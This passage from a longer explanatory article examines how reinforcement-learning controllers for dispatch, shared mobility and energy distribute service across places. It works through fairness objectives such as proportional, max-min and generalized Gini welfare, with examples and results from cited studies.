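The jointly trained policy reduced the average response time from 11.7 minutes to 9.4 and the number of dropped calls per simulation from 110 to 92. Training only the dispatcher reduced the average response time to 9.5 minutes. The slowest 5 percent of responses still took at least 22 minutes, the same as under the policy based on real patrols. This test did not use the equity weights. The paper gives no results by neighborhood, so it does not show whether the slow responses were concentrated in one place.

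#### Patrol time as a benefit or a burden

Repasky and colleagues suggest that a fair policy could divide patrol time in proportion to each area's size. By that standard, cars should spend about five times as long in the quiet area as in the busy one. Under the fair policy, they spent 1.4 times as long in the quiet area as in the busy one, compared with 0.93 times under the efficient policy and 0.91 times under the heuristic.

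This standard treats patrols as a service that everyone wants. A nearby ambulance benefits almost anyone who might get sick, but more police on a street can also mean more stops and searches, including of people who have done nothing wrong. Repasky and colleagues cite research on how to limit the disproportionate police contact with minorities that can result when patrols are concentrated in high-crime areas. Patrols can also increase the number of offenses recorded in an area, which may then look like a greater need for police. A city evaluating such a controller should therefore measure responses to calls for help separately from patrol time.

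### Emergency dispatch under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they evaluate emergency calls, or dispatch or prioritize police, firefighters and medical aid. Providers that train these systems on data must use relevant and sufficiently representative data and take into account the geographical setting where the system will operate. They must also look for biases that could affect people's health and safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to prevent and reduce them. An ambulance dispatcher trained on records with few rural emergencies could therefore raise a compliance problem even if no protected group is involved. But the Act does not require equal response times or a minimum level of service everywhere. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed the start of these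 duties from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

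## What happens to equity when the objective leaves it out

A controller with no fairness term can still serve places fairly evenly, and a small calculation shows when to expect this. Suppose a controller divides ten units of a service between districts A and B. Each unit is worth 1.0 in A and 1.1 in B, however many units the district already has. The total benefit is

$$1.0\,x_A + 1.1\,x_B, \qquad x_A + x_B = 10$$

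where $x_A$ and $x_B$ are the units each district gets. Moving a unit from A to B always adds 0.1, so the best plan gives B everything. The total is then 11, compared with 10.5 for an equal split.

Now suppose the first units in a district do more good than later ones, so that the total is

$$1.0\sqrt{x_A} + 1.1\sqrt{x_B}$$

At the best split, one more unit must be worth the same in both districts, since otherwise moving it would raise the total. Setting the two derivatives equal gives

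$$\frac{1.0}{2\sqrt{x_A}} = \frac{1.1}{2\sqrt{x_B}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{x_B}{x_A} = 1.1^2 = 1.21$$

District A gets 4.5 units and B gets 5.5. A perfectly equal split would lower the total by only 0.1 percent.

More generally, if $x$ units produce a benefit of $b\,x^p$, with $p$ between 0 and 1, and each unit costs $c$, the best split is

$$\frac{x_B}{x_A} = \left(\frac{b_B/c_B}{b_A/c_A}\right)^{1/(1-p)}$$

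With $p$ at 0.9, returns diminish slowly, and A's share drops to 2.8 units while B gets 7.2. If we use square roots again but a unit costs twice as much in A as in B, a budget of ten buys 1.5 units for A and 7.1 for B. Without a fairness term in the objective, equity therefore depends on how fast returns diminish and how much costs differ between places.

### Position, density and congestion

The cases from transport, electricity, water and emergency response include both outcomes. Location mostly works against equity because some places are harder to serve, such as the last home on a power line with solar panels or the downstream users of a river. When returns don't diminish, even a tiny difference between places can decide the whole allocation. In the example of two towns with equally risky power lines, a 1 percent difference in demand was enough for the same town to be blacked out every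 day.

Density is usually an advantage, because a vehicle can serve more people per hour in a busy place. Lyft's formula gives lower scores to trips that end where drivers earn little, and a police dispatch model trained for speed widened the gap between a busy area and a quiet one. But density can also be a disadvantage. New York's fire department, for example, looked for fire companies to close where average response times were unusually short.

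Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Same-Day Delivery with Fair Customer Service*, tested distance and density separately. They simulated a learned dispatcher that accepts or refuses about 500 delivery requests a day from two regions. In one layout, both regions had equal numbers of requests, but the depot was in the middle of one. In the other, both regions were equally far from the depot, but one had 100 requests and the other 400. The table shows the share of requests served in each region, with the disadvantaged region first. The fairness term rewarded a higher service rate in the worse-served region.

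| Disadvantage | Vehicles | No fairness term | With fairness term | Fall in total requests served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far from depot | 3 | 27% and 66% | 43% and 45% | 5.3% |
| Far from depot | 5 | 61% and 76% | 66% and 71% | 0.5% |
| Few requests | 3 | 5% and 62% | 46% and 47% | 6.2% |
| Few requests | 5 | 59% and 78% | 66% and 71% | 5.8% |

With three vehicles and no fairness term, the sparse region got almost no service. Adding two vehicles reduced the gap from 57 percentage points to 19, probably because the dispatcher had already accepted most of the easy requests in the dense region. Similarly, in the two-district example, if B can use only six units, the other four go to A even with constant returns.

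Averaged over all four settings, the gap was small in the first two hours of the day and grew once the vehicles were busy. People in the disadvantaged region had to order early to have a good chance of a delivery.

Congestion can make allocation more equitable because it creates diminishing returns. Another car on a jammed street moves slowly and delays the cars behind it, so a controller that only minimizes delay can do better by using other streets. SPARE reduced the disparity between Manhattan's zones by 45 percent, mainly by routing cars around jams. Quiet districts of San Francisco also appeared to gain when a learned controller stopped ambulances from clustering in busy ones, although its objective included only the average response time.

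A designer's description of a reward doesn't reliably indicate whether the reward includes equity. OPTIC-ER's reward, for example, leads to the same decisions as minimizing travel time.

### When poor service lowers recorded demand

Controllers usually estimate the benefit of serving a place from records of demand, which can fall when poor service leads people to stop trying.

Suppose 100 people a day request rides in each of two districts, and the fleet can serve 140. The dispatcher serves 80 percent of requests in B, which is easier to reach, and uses its remaining capacity in A. Chen and colleagues model customers' reactions to delivery service with a monthly update that also works for this example:

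$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \lambda_{\text{old}}\,(1 + r - r^{*})$$

Here $\lambda$ is the number of daily requests from a district, $r$ is its service rate, and $r^{*}$ is the rate customers expect, set at 0.7.

| | Requests, A | Rides, A | Service rate, A | Requests, B | Rides, B | Service rate, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 100 | 60 | 60% | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| Second month | 90 | 52 | 58% | 110 | 88 | 80% |

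After the second month, the formula gives 79 daily requests in A and 121 in B. A planner who looked only at these numbers would send more cars to B. In A, the service rate fell by only two points while the number of rides fell by 13 percent, so the rate is a poor way to detect the decline. As a share of the original 100 requests, A's service rate in the second month was 52 percent.

Studies support individual steps in this loop. *Bike-Share Systems* estimates from data on the Vélib' bikes in Paris that raising the chance of finding a bike by 10 percent would raise ridership by about 12 percent. Three-fourths of the increase would come from fewer people giving up after failing to find a bike, and the rest from greater interest in the service. People also seem to react this way to public services. *The effect of bureaucratic responsiveness on citizen participation* (2017) examined reports on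 FixMyStreet, a website for reporting problems such as potholes. People whose first report succeeded were 57 percent more likely to file a second, although people who get results may also be more persistent.

*Estimating Real Demand Using a Flipped Queueing Model* (2025) infers some of the missing demand from how quickly riders take each vehicle that becomes available. Suppose ten scooters an hour arrive at a corner, one at a time, and each stands there for three minutes on average before someone takes it. The records show ten trips an hour, but riders are arriving about every three minutes, or twenty times an hour, so about half of them find no scooter.

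The method's estimates for Voi's shared scooters in Berlin in April 2021 show that evening shortages were most frequent in moderately popular areas, generally away from the center. One fitted line suggests that quiet areas lose a larger share of their demand, but another analysis in the same paper suggests that the unmet share is similar everywhere. In Manhattan, shared bikes ran short in residential areas in the morning and in office districts in the evening.

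Low recorded demand can also partly reflect low actual demand. *Estimating Censored Spatial-Temporal Demand with Applications to Shared Micromobility* (2023) found some demand in many places where scooters were rarely available, but much less than in the busiest areas. Other places had too little data for any estimate, so a controller would need to put scooters there to measure demand.

None of these studies follows a deployed controller through the full loop, in which poor service leads to fewer requests and then to even less service. Researchers have only modeled this loop for controllers or warned about it. *Scaling the Queue* (2026), which trains a controller to prioritize complaints to New York City's government, warns that retraining the controller on its own results could gradually reduce attention to areas where it escalates few complaints. The paper suggests escalating a random sample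 of low-priority complaints to check whether the controller is missing serious ones.

The idea is much older in public transport. Bar-Yosef, Martens and Benenson (2012), in *A model of the vicious cycle of a bus line*, cite earlier accounts of unregulated operators that cut service as ridership falls and lose more riders as a result. In their model, whether a line declines or grows depends on the number of potential passengers and the share who are captive, meaning they have no other way to travel.

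### Heating and batteries in 25 homes

Some controllers spread a burden more evenly than others even though none has a fairness term. Mohammadi, Kramer and Nagy (2026), in *Coordination Architecture Shapes Continuous Demand Response Outcomes in Building Districts*, simulated 25 homes with heat pumps, solar panels and batteries in a cold climate like Vermont's. The homes had to keep their total electricity use constant. Mohammadi and colleagues fitted the controllers to January data and tested them on February data.

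They compared model predictive control, in which one optimizer ran every home, with two learned systems in which each home had its own controller. In the first, independent controllers learned separately from a shared reward. In the second, controllers trained jointly using information about the whole district, but afterwards used only their own home's data. A hybrid used a central optimizer for the batteries and a learned controller in each home for the heating.

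The last column of the table shows how evenly the adjustments were spread across homes. For each hour, Mohammadi and colleagues calculated how much each home's electricity use differed from its use under simple fixed rules, then took the standard deviation across homes. The column reports the median of these hourly values.

| Controller | Average error in total load | Time outside 20–24 °C | Discomfort per home (degree-hours) | Spread of adjustments (kWh) |
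|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 42.3% | 14.1% | 26.8 | – |
| Model predictive control | 8.8% | 24.8% | 105.9 | 1.85 |
| Learned, independent | 24.8% | 17.5% | 46.9 | 1.70 |
| Learned, jointly trained | 37.8% | 19.2% | 125.6 | 1.19 |
| Hybrid | 4.8% | 16.8% | 102.5 | 1.18 |

The learned controllers' reward penalized the average discomfort across homes and errors in the total load. Making one home 5 degrees too cold therefore incurred the same discomfort penalty as making all 25 homes 0.2 degrees too cold. The optimizer's objective summed discomfort in a similar way but also penalized the square of each home's heating. This favors spreading the heating across homes, because two heaters at half power incur half the penalty of one at full power. If anything, the optimizer's objective favored sharing more than the learned controllers' reward did, yet the optimizer's adjustments were the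 least even.

Mohammadi and colleagues attribute this to the controller's view of the whole district, which let it find the homes with the most flexible heating and use them repeatedly. A controller that observes only its own home cannot shift work onto a particular neighbor. The greater evenness may therefore have come from dividing control among homes rather than from learning itself.

The independent controllers' spread was only 8 percent smaller than the optimizer's. The jointly trained controllers had a much smaller spread, but they did little to control total load, and their average error was close to that of the fixed rules. A controller that copied the fixed rules exactly would have a spread of zero. The hybrid is a better example than the jointly trained controllers because it had both a small spread and the lowest average error, although its hour-to-hour errors were about as large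 as the optimizer's.

Distributing electricity adjustments evenly also did not make homes equally comfortable. The jointly trained controllers caused the most discomfort, with large and lasting temperature problems in some homes. In a fairness audit, the temperature in the worst-off home would be at least as informative as the spread of electricity adjustments.

### Shared vehicles with and without a fairness term

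*A Fairness-Oriented Reinforcement Learning Approach for the Operation and Control* (Cederle, Piron and colleagues, 2024) isolated the effect of a fairness term by training the same controller with and without one. Twice a day, the controller decides how many shared bikes or scooters to add to or remove from each area of an imaginary city. In the most detailed version, the city has five types of area, ranging from the edge type, with 60 areas, to the central type, with 10.

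Without the fairness term, the reward subtracts 20 points for each truck visit to the edge, 2 for each visit to the center, and 1 for every user who finds no vehicle. It also subtracts a penalty when the number of vehicles is far from expected demand. Leaving aside that penalty and later effects, a visit to the edge is worthwhile only if it lets at least 21 more users find a vehicle, compared with 3 in the center. Demand is also higher in the center, which further favors visits there.

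The fairness term changes how much each failure counts:

$$\text{penalty for a failure in area type } m = 1 + \beta\,\chi(m)$$

The factor $\chi$ ranges from 1 at the edge to −1 in the center, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the term. At $\beta = 1$, the penalty for a failure is 2 points at the edge and zero in the center.

Compared with $\beta = 0$, this setting reduced the Gini coefficient of failure probabilities by 86.3 percent and raised the operator's cost by 30.0 percent. The cost is a weighted score of truck visits, failures and vehicles, so the increase doesn't translate directly into money. The average failure rate across areas also fell, but not enough to offset the additional visits and vehicles.

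The large initial gap partly reflects the tenfold difference in truck costs that Cederle and colleagues assumed. An operator with similar costs everywhere would probably start with a smaller gap and pay less to close it. Putting more weight on fairness did not always help. With only two or three types of area, the controller neglected the center so much at settings near $\beta = 1$ that a lower setting could achieve a better combination of cost and equality.

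The simulation keeps demand fixed, so better service at the edge cannot attract new users. If it did, the performance lost to fairness could be smaller over the long run.

### When long-run profit favors fairness

*Fairness as an Investment* examines this possibility for a firm that pays households to supply flexible energy. Households in its model don't cancel their contracts when the firm neglects them. Instead, those that the firm uses less have less energy available for later events. Leaving out random variation, the model is

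$$S_{t+1} = \beta S_t + \rho D_t, \qquad A_{t+1} = 1 - e^{-\eta S_{t+1}}$$

where $D_t$ is the energy a household supplies at event $t$, $S_t$ summarizes its past participation, and $A_{t+1}$ is how much it can offer next time. Here $\beta$ is how much past participation carries over, $\rho$ is the weight of the latest event, and $\eta$ sets how quickly the benefit of more participation levels off.

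The levelling off matters for the same reason as the square roots in the two-district example. The paper estimates $\eta$ at about 6, so a household with a participation score of 0.4 has 0.91 units available, and one with a score of zero has none. If both households have a score of 0.2, each has 0.70 units, for a total of 1.40. Spreading the same participation over two households gives the firm 54 percent more energy to sell at the next event.

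A firm that knew these equations and maximized profit over all events would have a reason to spread its requests among households even without a fairness term. The firm in the study doesn't know them and calls on the cheapest households first. Limiting the differences between households partly makes up for this lack of planning. The paper also tests a flexible limit, which loosens whenever strict equality would reduce the total energy supplied.

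The simulation used 257 households from a Norwegian field experiment and 225 events. As the fairness limit tightened, the Gini coefficient of the energy supplied fell from 0.36–0.38 to about 0.25. Moderate limits raised long-run profit, but near-equality reduced the gain, and under the strict version of the limit, near-equality could leave the firm worse off than with no limit. The firm earned more under the flexible version than under the strict one, at almost the same Gini coefficient.

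The data give only limited support for the size of the gain. Households that had recently responded more to price incentives also responded more the next time, but some may have been more willing all along. The estimate of $\eta$ comes from about 54 households whose behavior fitted the curve reasonably well. The study multiplied wholesale electricity prices by about 40 so that every household would be profitable to use. At actual prices, the firm would lose money on many of them, and keeping them available would be worth less.

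#### Where the argument fails

The profit case for fairness depends on how strongly people react to service. When *Fairness as an Investment* reduced the effect of participation on later availability, the gain shrank, and strong fairness limits became unprofitable. If availability rose linearly with participation, spreading requests would not increase the total. In the year-long delivery simulation by Chen and colleagues, the fairer dispatcher overtook the one with no fairness term in customers served only if people expected at least 70 percent of requests to succeed.

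A fairness rule also has to address whatever makes people leave. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) shows mathematically that a rule that looks fair can still drive one group away if it equalizes something else. For example, a ride-hailing company could serve the same share of requests in every district and still lose riders in the districts with the longest waits.

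Losing some riders even increases profit. If a trip to a remote district brings in $10 and costs $12, the company saves $2 for every such request it no longer receives. Lyft's value function also covers only the next few hours, so if a match led a rider to delete the app a month later, the deletion would not affect that match's score.

The argument is weakest where people cannot leave. A household at the end of a power line cannot connect to another company's wires, and someone having a heart attack won't compare ambulance services. Bus passengers with no alternative keep riding when service gets worse, which keeps recorded demand up but gives a profit-seeking operator little reason to improve. In the two-district example, a monopoly that neglects A this year loses nothing in A next year, so planning further ahead doesn't change the split between districts.

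Customers of a monopoly can still complain to a regulator or vote for different officials, and that pressure can cost the company money. But they first have to know they are losing something, and most participants in the South Australian interviews and focus groups had never heard of curtailment.

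## Methods for writing equity into a controller

Where customers cannot leave and rarely complain, whether service is even across areas usually depends on what designers write into the controller's objective or constraints. Designers can use several general methods, each of which can fail in known ways.

The two districts with benefits of 1.0 and 1.1 per unit are a convenient test. With ten units to divide, the largest total comes from giving B everything. A designer could instead maximize the sum of the logarithms of the two benefits, a rule known as proportional fairness:

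$$\log x_A + \log(1.1\,x_B) = \log x_A + \log x_B + \log 1.1$$

The last term is the same for every split, so the best split is 5 units each. Max-min fairness makes the two benefits equal, which requires $x_A = 1.1\,x_B$, or 5.24 units for A and 4.76 for B.

The table gives each rule's price of fairness, a measure that Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011) introduced in *The Price of Fairness*. For proportional fairness, it is (11 − 10.5) / 11.

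| Rule | Units for A | Units for B | Total benefit | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 0 | 10 | 11.00 | 0% |
| Sum of logarithms | 5 | 5 | 10.50 | 4.5% |
| Max-min | 5.24 | 4.76 | 10.48 | 4.8% |

*Price of Fairness for Allocating a Bounded Resource* (2015) proves that with two recipients, proportional fairness never produces a smaller total than max-min fairness. Cao, Ding and Granot show in *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2023) that if both recipients could gain the same amount by taking everything, proportional fairness produces a total at most 6.7 percent below the largest possible. Their version of max-min fairness for two recipients is the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which would also choose 5 and 5 here because that gives each district half of its maximum.

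The price of fairness is much higher when places differ widely in how much they benefit from each unit. If a unit is worth only 0.1 in A, proportional fairness still divides the units equally, and the price is 45 percent. Equalizing the benefits requires giving A 9.17 units, which reduces the total benefit to 1.83 and raises the price to 83 percent. Cao and colleagues find that the worst case has one recipient with a large possible gain and many with tiny ones. According to *Asymptotic Max-Min Fair Allocation with Random Utilities* (2026), the worst-case price of max-min fairness may approach 100 percent as the number of recipients grows. However, the paper cites a max-min allocation that comes close to the largest total under restrictive assumptions, so the worst case is a poor guide to typical cases.

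### Why raising a district's weight may not work

An obvious way to help a neglected district is to count its benefit more heavily. With a weight of $w$ on A, the objective becomes

$$w\,x_A + 1.1\,x_B$$

B gets all ten units if $w$ is below 1.1, and A gets them if it is above 1.1. At exactly 1.1, all splits tie. Raising the weight from 1.09 to 1.11 therefore moves all ten units from B to A, and no weight makes an even split uniquely optimal.

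*Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem at an imaginary delivery company. Its engineers raise the reward for serving neglected locations, and the controller then neglects others. In the paper's taxi simulation, no set of weights led the controller to serve every route. In another simulation, a controller collecting gold, gems and swords mostly ignored the swords. When the researchers raised the value of swords to 50, it ignored the gems.

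Weights are more useful when returns diminish. In the square-root version of the two-district example, raising the weight from 1.09 to 1.11 moves A's share only from 4.95 to 5.05 units.

### Inequality penalties and leveling down

Subtracting a measure of inequality from the objective can give worse service a higher score. For the three-zone city with service rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, suppose the objective is the mean rate minus $\lambda$ times the standard deviation. The city scores $0.70 - 0.216\lambda$, while a city with a rate of 0.4 everywhere scores 0.40. The second city scores higher once $\lambda$ exceeds 1.39, although no zone in it has better service. When $\lambda$ is above 1.08, a small cut in zone A's service raises the first city's score.

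*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls this leveling down, and criticizes many fairness measures in machine learning for allowing it.

Including efficiency in the reward does not always prevent it. Jiang and Lu (2019), in *Learning Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems*, designed FEN, a method for training many controllers that share a resource. The reward for controller $i$ is

$$\frac{\bar{u}/c}{\epsilon + \left|u_i/\bar{u} - 1\right|}$$

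where $u_i$ is its average benefit so far, $\bar{u}$ is the average across all controllers, $c$ is a scaling constant and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. A high average raises the reward, and a gap from the average in either direction lowers it.

With $c$ at 1 and $\epsilon$ at 0.1, the rewards for the three zones would be 1.8, 2.9 and 1.3. If every zone were at 0.4, each reward would be 4.0. Jiang and Lu prove that the best policies use the whole resource and share it equally, but their proof assumes that controllers can divide unused resources in any proportion. If nothing can raise zone C above 0.4, cutting service in A and B to the same level would increase the rewards.

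*Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zimmer, Glanois and colleagues, 2021) tested FEN in a traffic simulation where nine controllers each ran the lights at one intersection. FEN spread waiting more evenly than lights that changed at random, but it had the longest total waiting time of any method tested.

Max-min fairness avoids leveling down to a common rate. If the best equal outcome is 0.4 everywhere, the max-min solution gives every zone at least 0.4. Eaton, Hussing and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces*.

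### A constraint that holds only on average

Suppose a city guarantees district A a benefit of at least 4. An optimizer gives A 4 units and B 6, for a total of 10.6. In RL, the usual approach is a Lagrange multiplier, which HCRide uses to limit trips to places that drivers avoid. With a multiplier $\mu$, the training objective is

$$x_A + 1.1\,x_B + \mu\,(x_A - 4) = (1+\mu)\,x_A + 1.1\,x_B - 4\mu$$

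For any fixed $\mu$, the objective is another weighted sum. When $\mu$ is below 0.1, the best policy gives B everything, which violates the guarantee, so training raises $\mu$. Once $\mu$ passes 0.1, the best policy gives A everything, and training lowers $\mu$ again.

If 40 percent of training rounds use the policy that favors A, the average benefits are 4 for A and 6.6 for B. These averages meet the guarantee exactly, but a city that runs either policy alone leaves one district with nothing. Diminishing returns would reduce these swings, but the benefits under a single policy can still differ from the average.

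Eaton and colleagues warn that their own method has this weakness. It produces a mixture of policies that satisfies the constraints on average, while any one policy in the mixture may violate them badly. Their remedy is to count shortfalls without letting surpluses offset them:

$$\max(0,\ 4 - x_A)$$

In the example, A's shortfall is 4 in 60 percent of rounds, for an average of 2.4. That average reaches zero only if every policy in the mixture meets the guarantee. Even then, A could fall below the guaranteed level on a given day, because the guarantee applies to a policy's expected result.

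A learned policy can also violate a limit because training was imperfect or conditions changed. The power-repair controller for Tallahassee violated its limit even in simulation.

#### Many overlapping groups

Constraints become harder to manage when places belong to several groups at once. A neighborhood can be poor, rural and mostly elderly, and meeting a minimum for each of those groups separately does not protect people in all three. With $d$ yes-or-no attributes, there are $2^d$ combinations, which is more than a million when $d = 20$.

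Eaton and colleagues avoid training with a separate multiplier for every combination by setting up a game between a learner and a regulator. The regulator finds the group with the largest shortfall and raises the weight on its reward, and the learner then trains on the new reward. The regulator does not have to check every group individually if the groups have a suitable structure, such as combinations of yes-or-no attributes. They prove that one version of the method finds a nearly optimal mixture in a reasonable number of steps, provided that standard RL can solve each reweighted problem. The simpler version used in the experiment is guaranteed only to find one eventually.

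In that experiment, a controller moved around a small network, and each visit to a node earned a reward for that node's group. Without constraints, the controller went to a well-connected node and stayed there, earning up to 0.3 per step. With a minimum of 0.04 per step for each group, the mixture met all the minimums after a few rounds. Higher minimums made the groups more equal but reduced the total reward.

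The experiment used only three non-overlapping groups, based on how many connections a node had, so it shows that the game can work but does not test it on a huge number of combinations. The minimum applied to each group's total reward. The only node in one group therefore needed many visits, while a group of ten nodes could have met the same minimum with a tenth as much reward per node.

### Welfare functions

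A welfare function combines the benefits of all places into one score. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, require three properties of a fair one. The score must rise when one place gains and none loses, stay the same when two places swap benefits, and rise when a better-off place gives some of its benefit to a worse-off one without reversing their positions. They use the generalized Gini welfare function:

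$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,u_{(i)}, \qquad w_1 > w_2 > \dots > w_n > 0$$

Here $u_{(1)}$ is the smallest benefit, $u_{(2)}$ the next smallest, and so on, so the worst-off place always has the largest weight. The objective approaches max-min fairness when nearly all the weight is on the worst-off place, and the ordinary total when the weights are nearly equal.

With weights of 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9, the three-zone city scores 0.59, and the city with 0.4 everywhere scores 0.40. Subtracting an inequality penalty, the mean times the Gini coefficient, from the mean gives the same score. This penalty cannot favor leveling down because every zone's weight remains positive. If a designer multiplied the penalty by more than 1.5, the best-served zone's weight would become negative, and cutting its service would raise the score.

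With the generalized Gini function, a small change in the weights can still cause a sudden jump in the allocation. In the two-district example, the best split is the max-min one if the weight on the worse-off district is more than 1.1 times the other weight, but B gets everything if it is less.

For a gradual adjustment, designers can use the α-fair family, which Reuel and Ma describe in their survey. It adds up

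$$U(u) = \frac{u^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha}$$

across places, with the logarithm replacing this expression when $\alpha$ is 1. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 gives the ordinary total, 1 gives proportional fairness, and very large values approach max-min fairness. At 0.1, A gets 2.98 units and B gets 7.02, at a price of 2.7 percent.

The Nash welfare function is the geometric mean of the places' benefits, and it ranks outcomes in the same order as the sum of the benefits' logarithms. Changing the unit used to measure one place's benefit doesn't affect which outcome is best. This could help on the Nile, where the countries' losses have no common scale, although negotiators would still have to agree on a zero point for each country.

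The same property can be a drawback, since the rule still gave district A half the units when a unit was worth only 0.1 there. Logarithms are also undefined for negative numbers, so Zimmer and colleagues could not apply their α-fair objective directly to traffic delays, which they counted as negative rewards. They used the generalized Gini function for traffic instead.

### Fair on average or fair every time

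When outcomes depend on chance, a designer has to decide whether to average before or after applying the welfare function. Suppose a controller tosses a coin once a year and gives everything to one of two districts. The expected benefits are 5 and 5.5, which give a Nash welfare of 5.24. But each year one of the districts gets nothing, so that year's welfare is zero. A policy that reliably gives each district a benefit of 4 has a welfare of 4, so it ranks below the coin toss if the designer averages before applying the function and above it if the designer averages after.

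Maximizing the welfare of expected totals favors the coin toss, while maximizing expected welfare favors the reliable policy. Fan and colleagues choose expected welfare to avoid treating a policy as fair when it is unfair every time it runs. This seems the better choice for most public services, because residents experience one actual year rather than an average of possible years.

#### Why a fair controller may need a memory

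Maximizing expected welfare often requires a record of past allocations. Suppose ten villages need water, and a truck has already supplied one of them, chosen at random. The next delivery can supply any nine. A controller that has a record of the first delivery can skip the village that already has water, so all ten get one delivery each. Without the record, it has a one-in-ten chance of skipping that village. If it skips a different one, that village gets nothing and the Nash welfare is zero. Fan and colleagues use a general version of this example to show that, with $n$ users, a policy without memory can achieve as little as $1/n$ of the best expected welfare.

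*Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) gives an example in which past rewards change the best choice under the generalized Gini function. Two users have received 10 and 0 so far, and the controller can now add either (0, 10) or (5, 5). The function puts a weight of 0.8 on the user with less and 0.2 on the user with more. If only future rewards count, (5, 5) is better, with a score of 5 against 2. If past rewards count too, the totals are (10, 10) and (15, 5), so adding (0, 10) is better, with a score of 10 against 7. The wildfire controller also takes the past into account, by keeping tallies of past outages.

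Siddique and colleagues (2020) prove that some policy without memory is optimal for the welfare of expected totals, though it may have to choose actions at random. They also point out that when later rewards count for less, the fairest plan can depend on where the controller starts. Recalculating halfway through may therefore lead the controller to abandon a plan that was optimal at the beginning. This conflicts with the usual RL shortcut of building the best long plan from the best shorter ones.

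#### Why nobody can promise the best Nash welfare

Fan and colleagues prove that maximizing expected Nash welfare is hard even when nothing is random and the controller knows everything about the system. They turn a problem already known to be hard, dividing indivisible items among people, into a control problem in which one item appears at each step and the controller chooses who gets it. A fast method for finding a nearly optimal policy would also find a nearly optimal division of the items. Earlier research shows that no fast method can get arbitrarily close to the best division in every case unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

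This worst-case result does not rule out good performance in a particular city. The welfare of expected totals is also much easier to maximize.

Fan and colleagues' own algorithm, Welfare Q-Learning, keeps a separate estimate of future reward for each user and chooses the action with the highest value of

$$W\!\left(R + \gamma^{c}\,Q(s,a)\right)$$

where $R$ lists what each user has received so far, $Q(s,a)$ lists the estimated future rewards after action $a$, and $c$ is the number of steps taken. The estimates provably settle down, but not necessarily on the best policy. In the taxi simulation, the algorithm had the highest Nash welfare of the methods tested and the second-highest total reward. It learned more slowly as the number of routes grew, which could be a problem in a city with hundreds of zones.

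### Changing the balance after training

Siddique and colleagues (2026) give the fairness weights to the network as an input and vary them during training, so the network does not need retraining whenever the weights change. In a simulation of sea otters and the abalone they eat, their controllers kept the two populations more balanced than a standard method did, even with weights not used in training. The other tests involved collecting resources and showing advertisements, so there is no evidence yet on how well the method works across places.

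Another option is to train a set of policies and let people choose, as in the Nile study. *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance* (Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues, 2024) narrows the Pareto front to its fairer members. Lorenz dominance compares the benefit of the worst-off place, then the combined benefit of the two worst-off places, and so on. In the simplified river example, the policy with scores of 9 and 2 has running totals of 2 and 11, while the balanced policy has 6 and 12. The balanced policy is higher on both, so the unequal one is removed. An adjustable version lets users decide how strict to be. In tests on transport planning in Xi'an and Amsterdam, the method outperformed common alternatives, particularly with many objectives.

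Both approaches train by trial and error, which is risky on a live power grid or in a working ambulance service. *FairDICE* (2025) addresses this by learning fair policies from existing records. Those records could still contain little about places that earlier systems rarely served.

### Training separate controllers to share

In some systems, each intersection or home has its own controller, and none observes outcomes across the whole system. Zimmer and colleagues split each controller into two networks. One learns to serve the controller's own users, and the other learns to increase a welfare function covering all users, using the first network's suggestion and reports from neighboring controllers. The self-interested network makes most of the decisions early in training, because a controller has to learn how to obtain a benefit before it can learn when to give it up. That network's share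 of decisions falls to zero by the halfway point.

Zimmer and colleagues call the method SOTO. In the traffic simulation, it achieved the lowest waiting times, even when controllers could communicate only with their neighbors during training. They prove that training approaches the best welfare to within a margin that depends on several approximations, including that each controller ignores how its actions affect other controllers' users.

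SOTO did much worse in a later test in *Beyond Scalar Welfare* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026). Four controllers shared one computer server, so an equal share was 25 percent of the time. The test compared four existing methods with and without an added equity constraint, enforced with a Lagrange multiplier. The table shows percentages of server time, without the constraint before the arrow and with it after.

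| Method | Server in use | Worst-off controller | Best-off controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOTO (generalized Gini) | 99 → 99 | 0 → 0 | 98 → 85 |
| COMA | 98 → 95 | 0 → 3 | 83 → 61 |
| FEN | 93 → 94 | 3 → 5 | 62 → 52 |
| WQMIX | 35 → 78 | 6 → 3 | 11 → 51 |

The constraint made three of the methods less unequal with little loss of performance, but the worst-off controller still got almost nothing. Without the constraint, WQMIX looked fairest only because it left the server idle most of the time. Nguyen and colleagues report that the constraint reduced their measure of inequity by about 20 to 60 percent across their experiments.

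That measure has a serious flaw. It calculates how far each controller's outcome is from the average, ignores gaps within a tolerance, and then measures how unevenly the remaining gaps are distributed:

$$H = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \left|e_i - \bar{e}\right|, \qquad e_i = \max\!\left(0,\ |x_i - \bar{x}| - \tau\bar{x}\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is the outcome of controller $i$, $\tau$ is the tolerance and $\bar{e}$ is the average of the remaining gaps. With only two places, both are always equally far from the average, so $H$ is zero even if one gets everything. $H$ is also zero if four places receive 20, 20, 0 and 0. Moving 10 units from the first place to the third gives 10, 20, 10 and 0, which is more equal, but $H$ rises to 10 when $\tau = 0$. This contradicts the paper's claim that such transfers never increase the measure. A controller trained to keep $H$ low could therefore leave half of a city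 unserved.

### Matching methods to cases

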